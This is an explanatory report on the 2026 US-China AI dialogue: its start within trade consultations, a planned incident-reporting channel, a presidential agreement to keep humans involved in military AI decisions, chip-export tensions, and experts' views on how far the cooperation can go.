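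The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, both governments announced further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House referring to "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council to AI.

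Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could eventually help governments agree on a capability threshold, but it wouldn't show either side where the other's chips are.

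The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not how much compute they own.

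Officials scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Ten days before that date, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Disputes over chips could easily damage these talks. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, the same officials could in principle trade access to chips for declarations of how the chips are used. They could also suspend the dialogue over a tariff dispute.

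Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to keep their options open. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Such a system would cover only the companies each government already knows about, so it would miss undeclared clusters.
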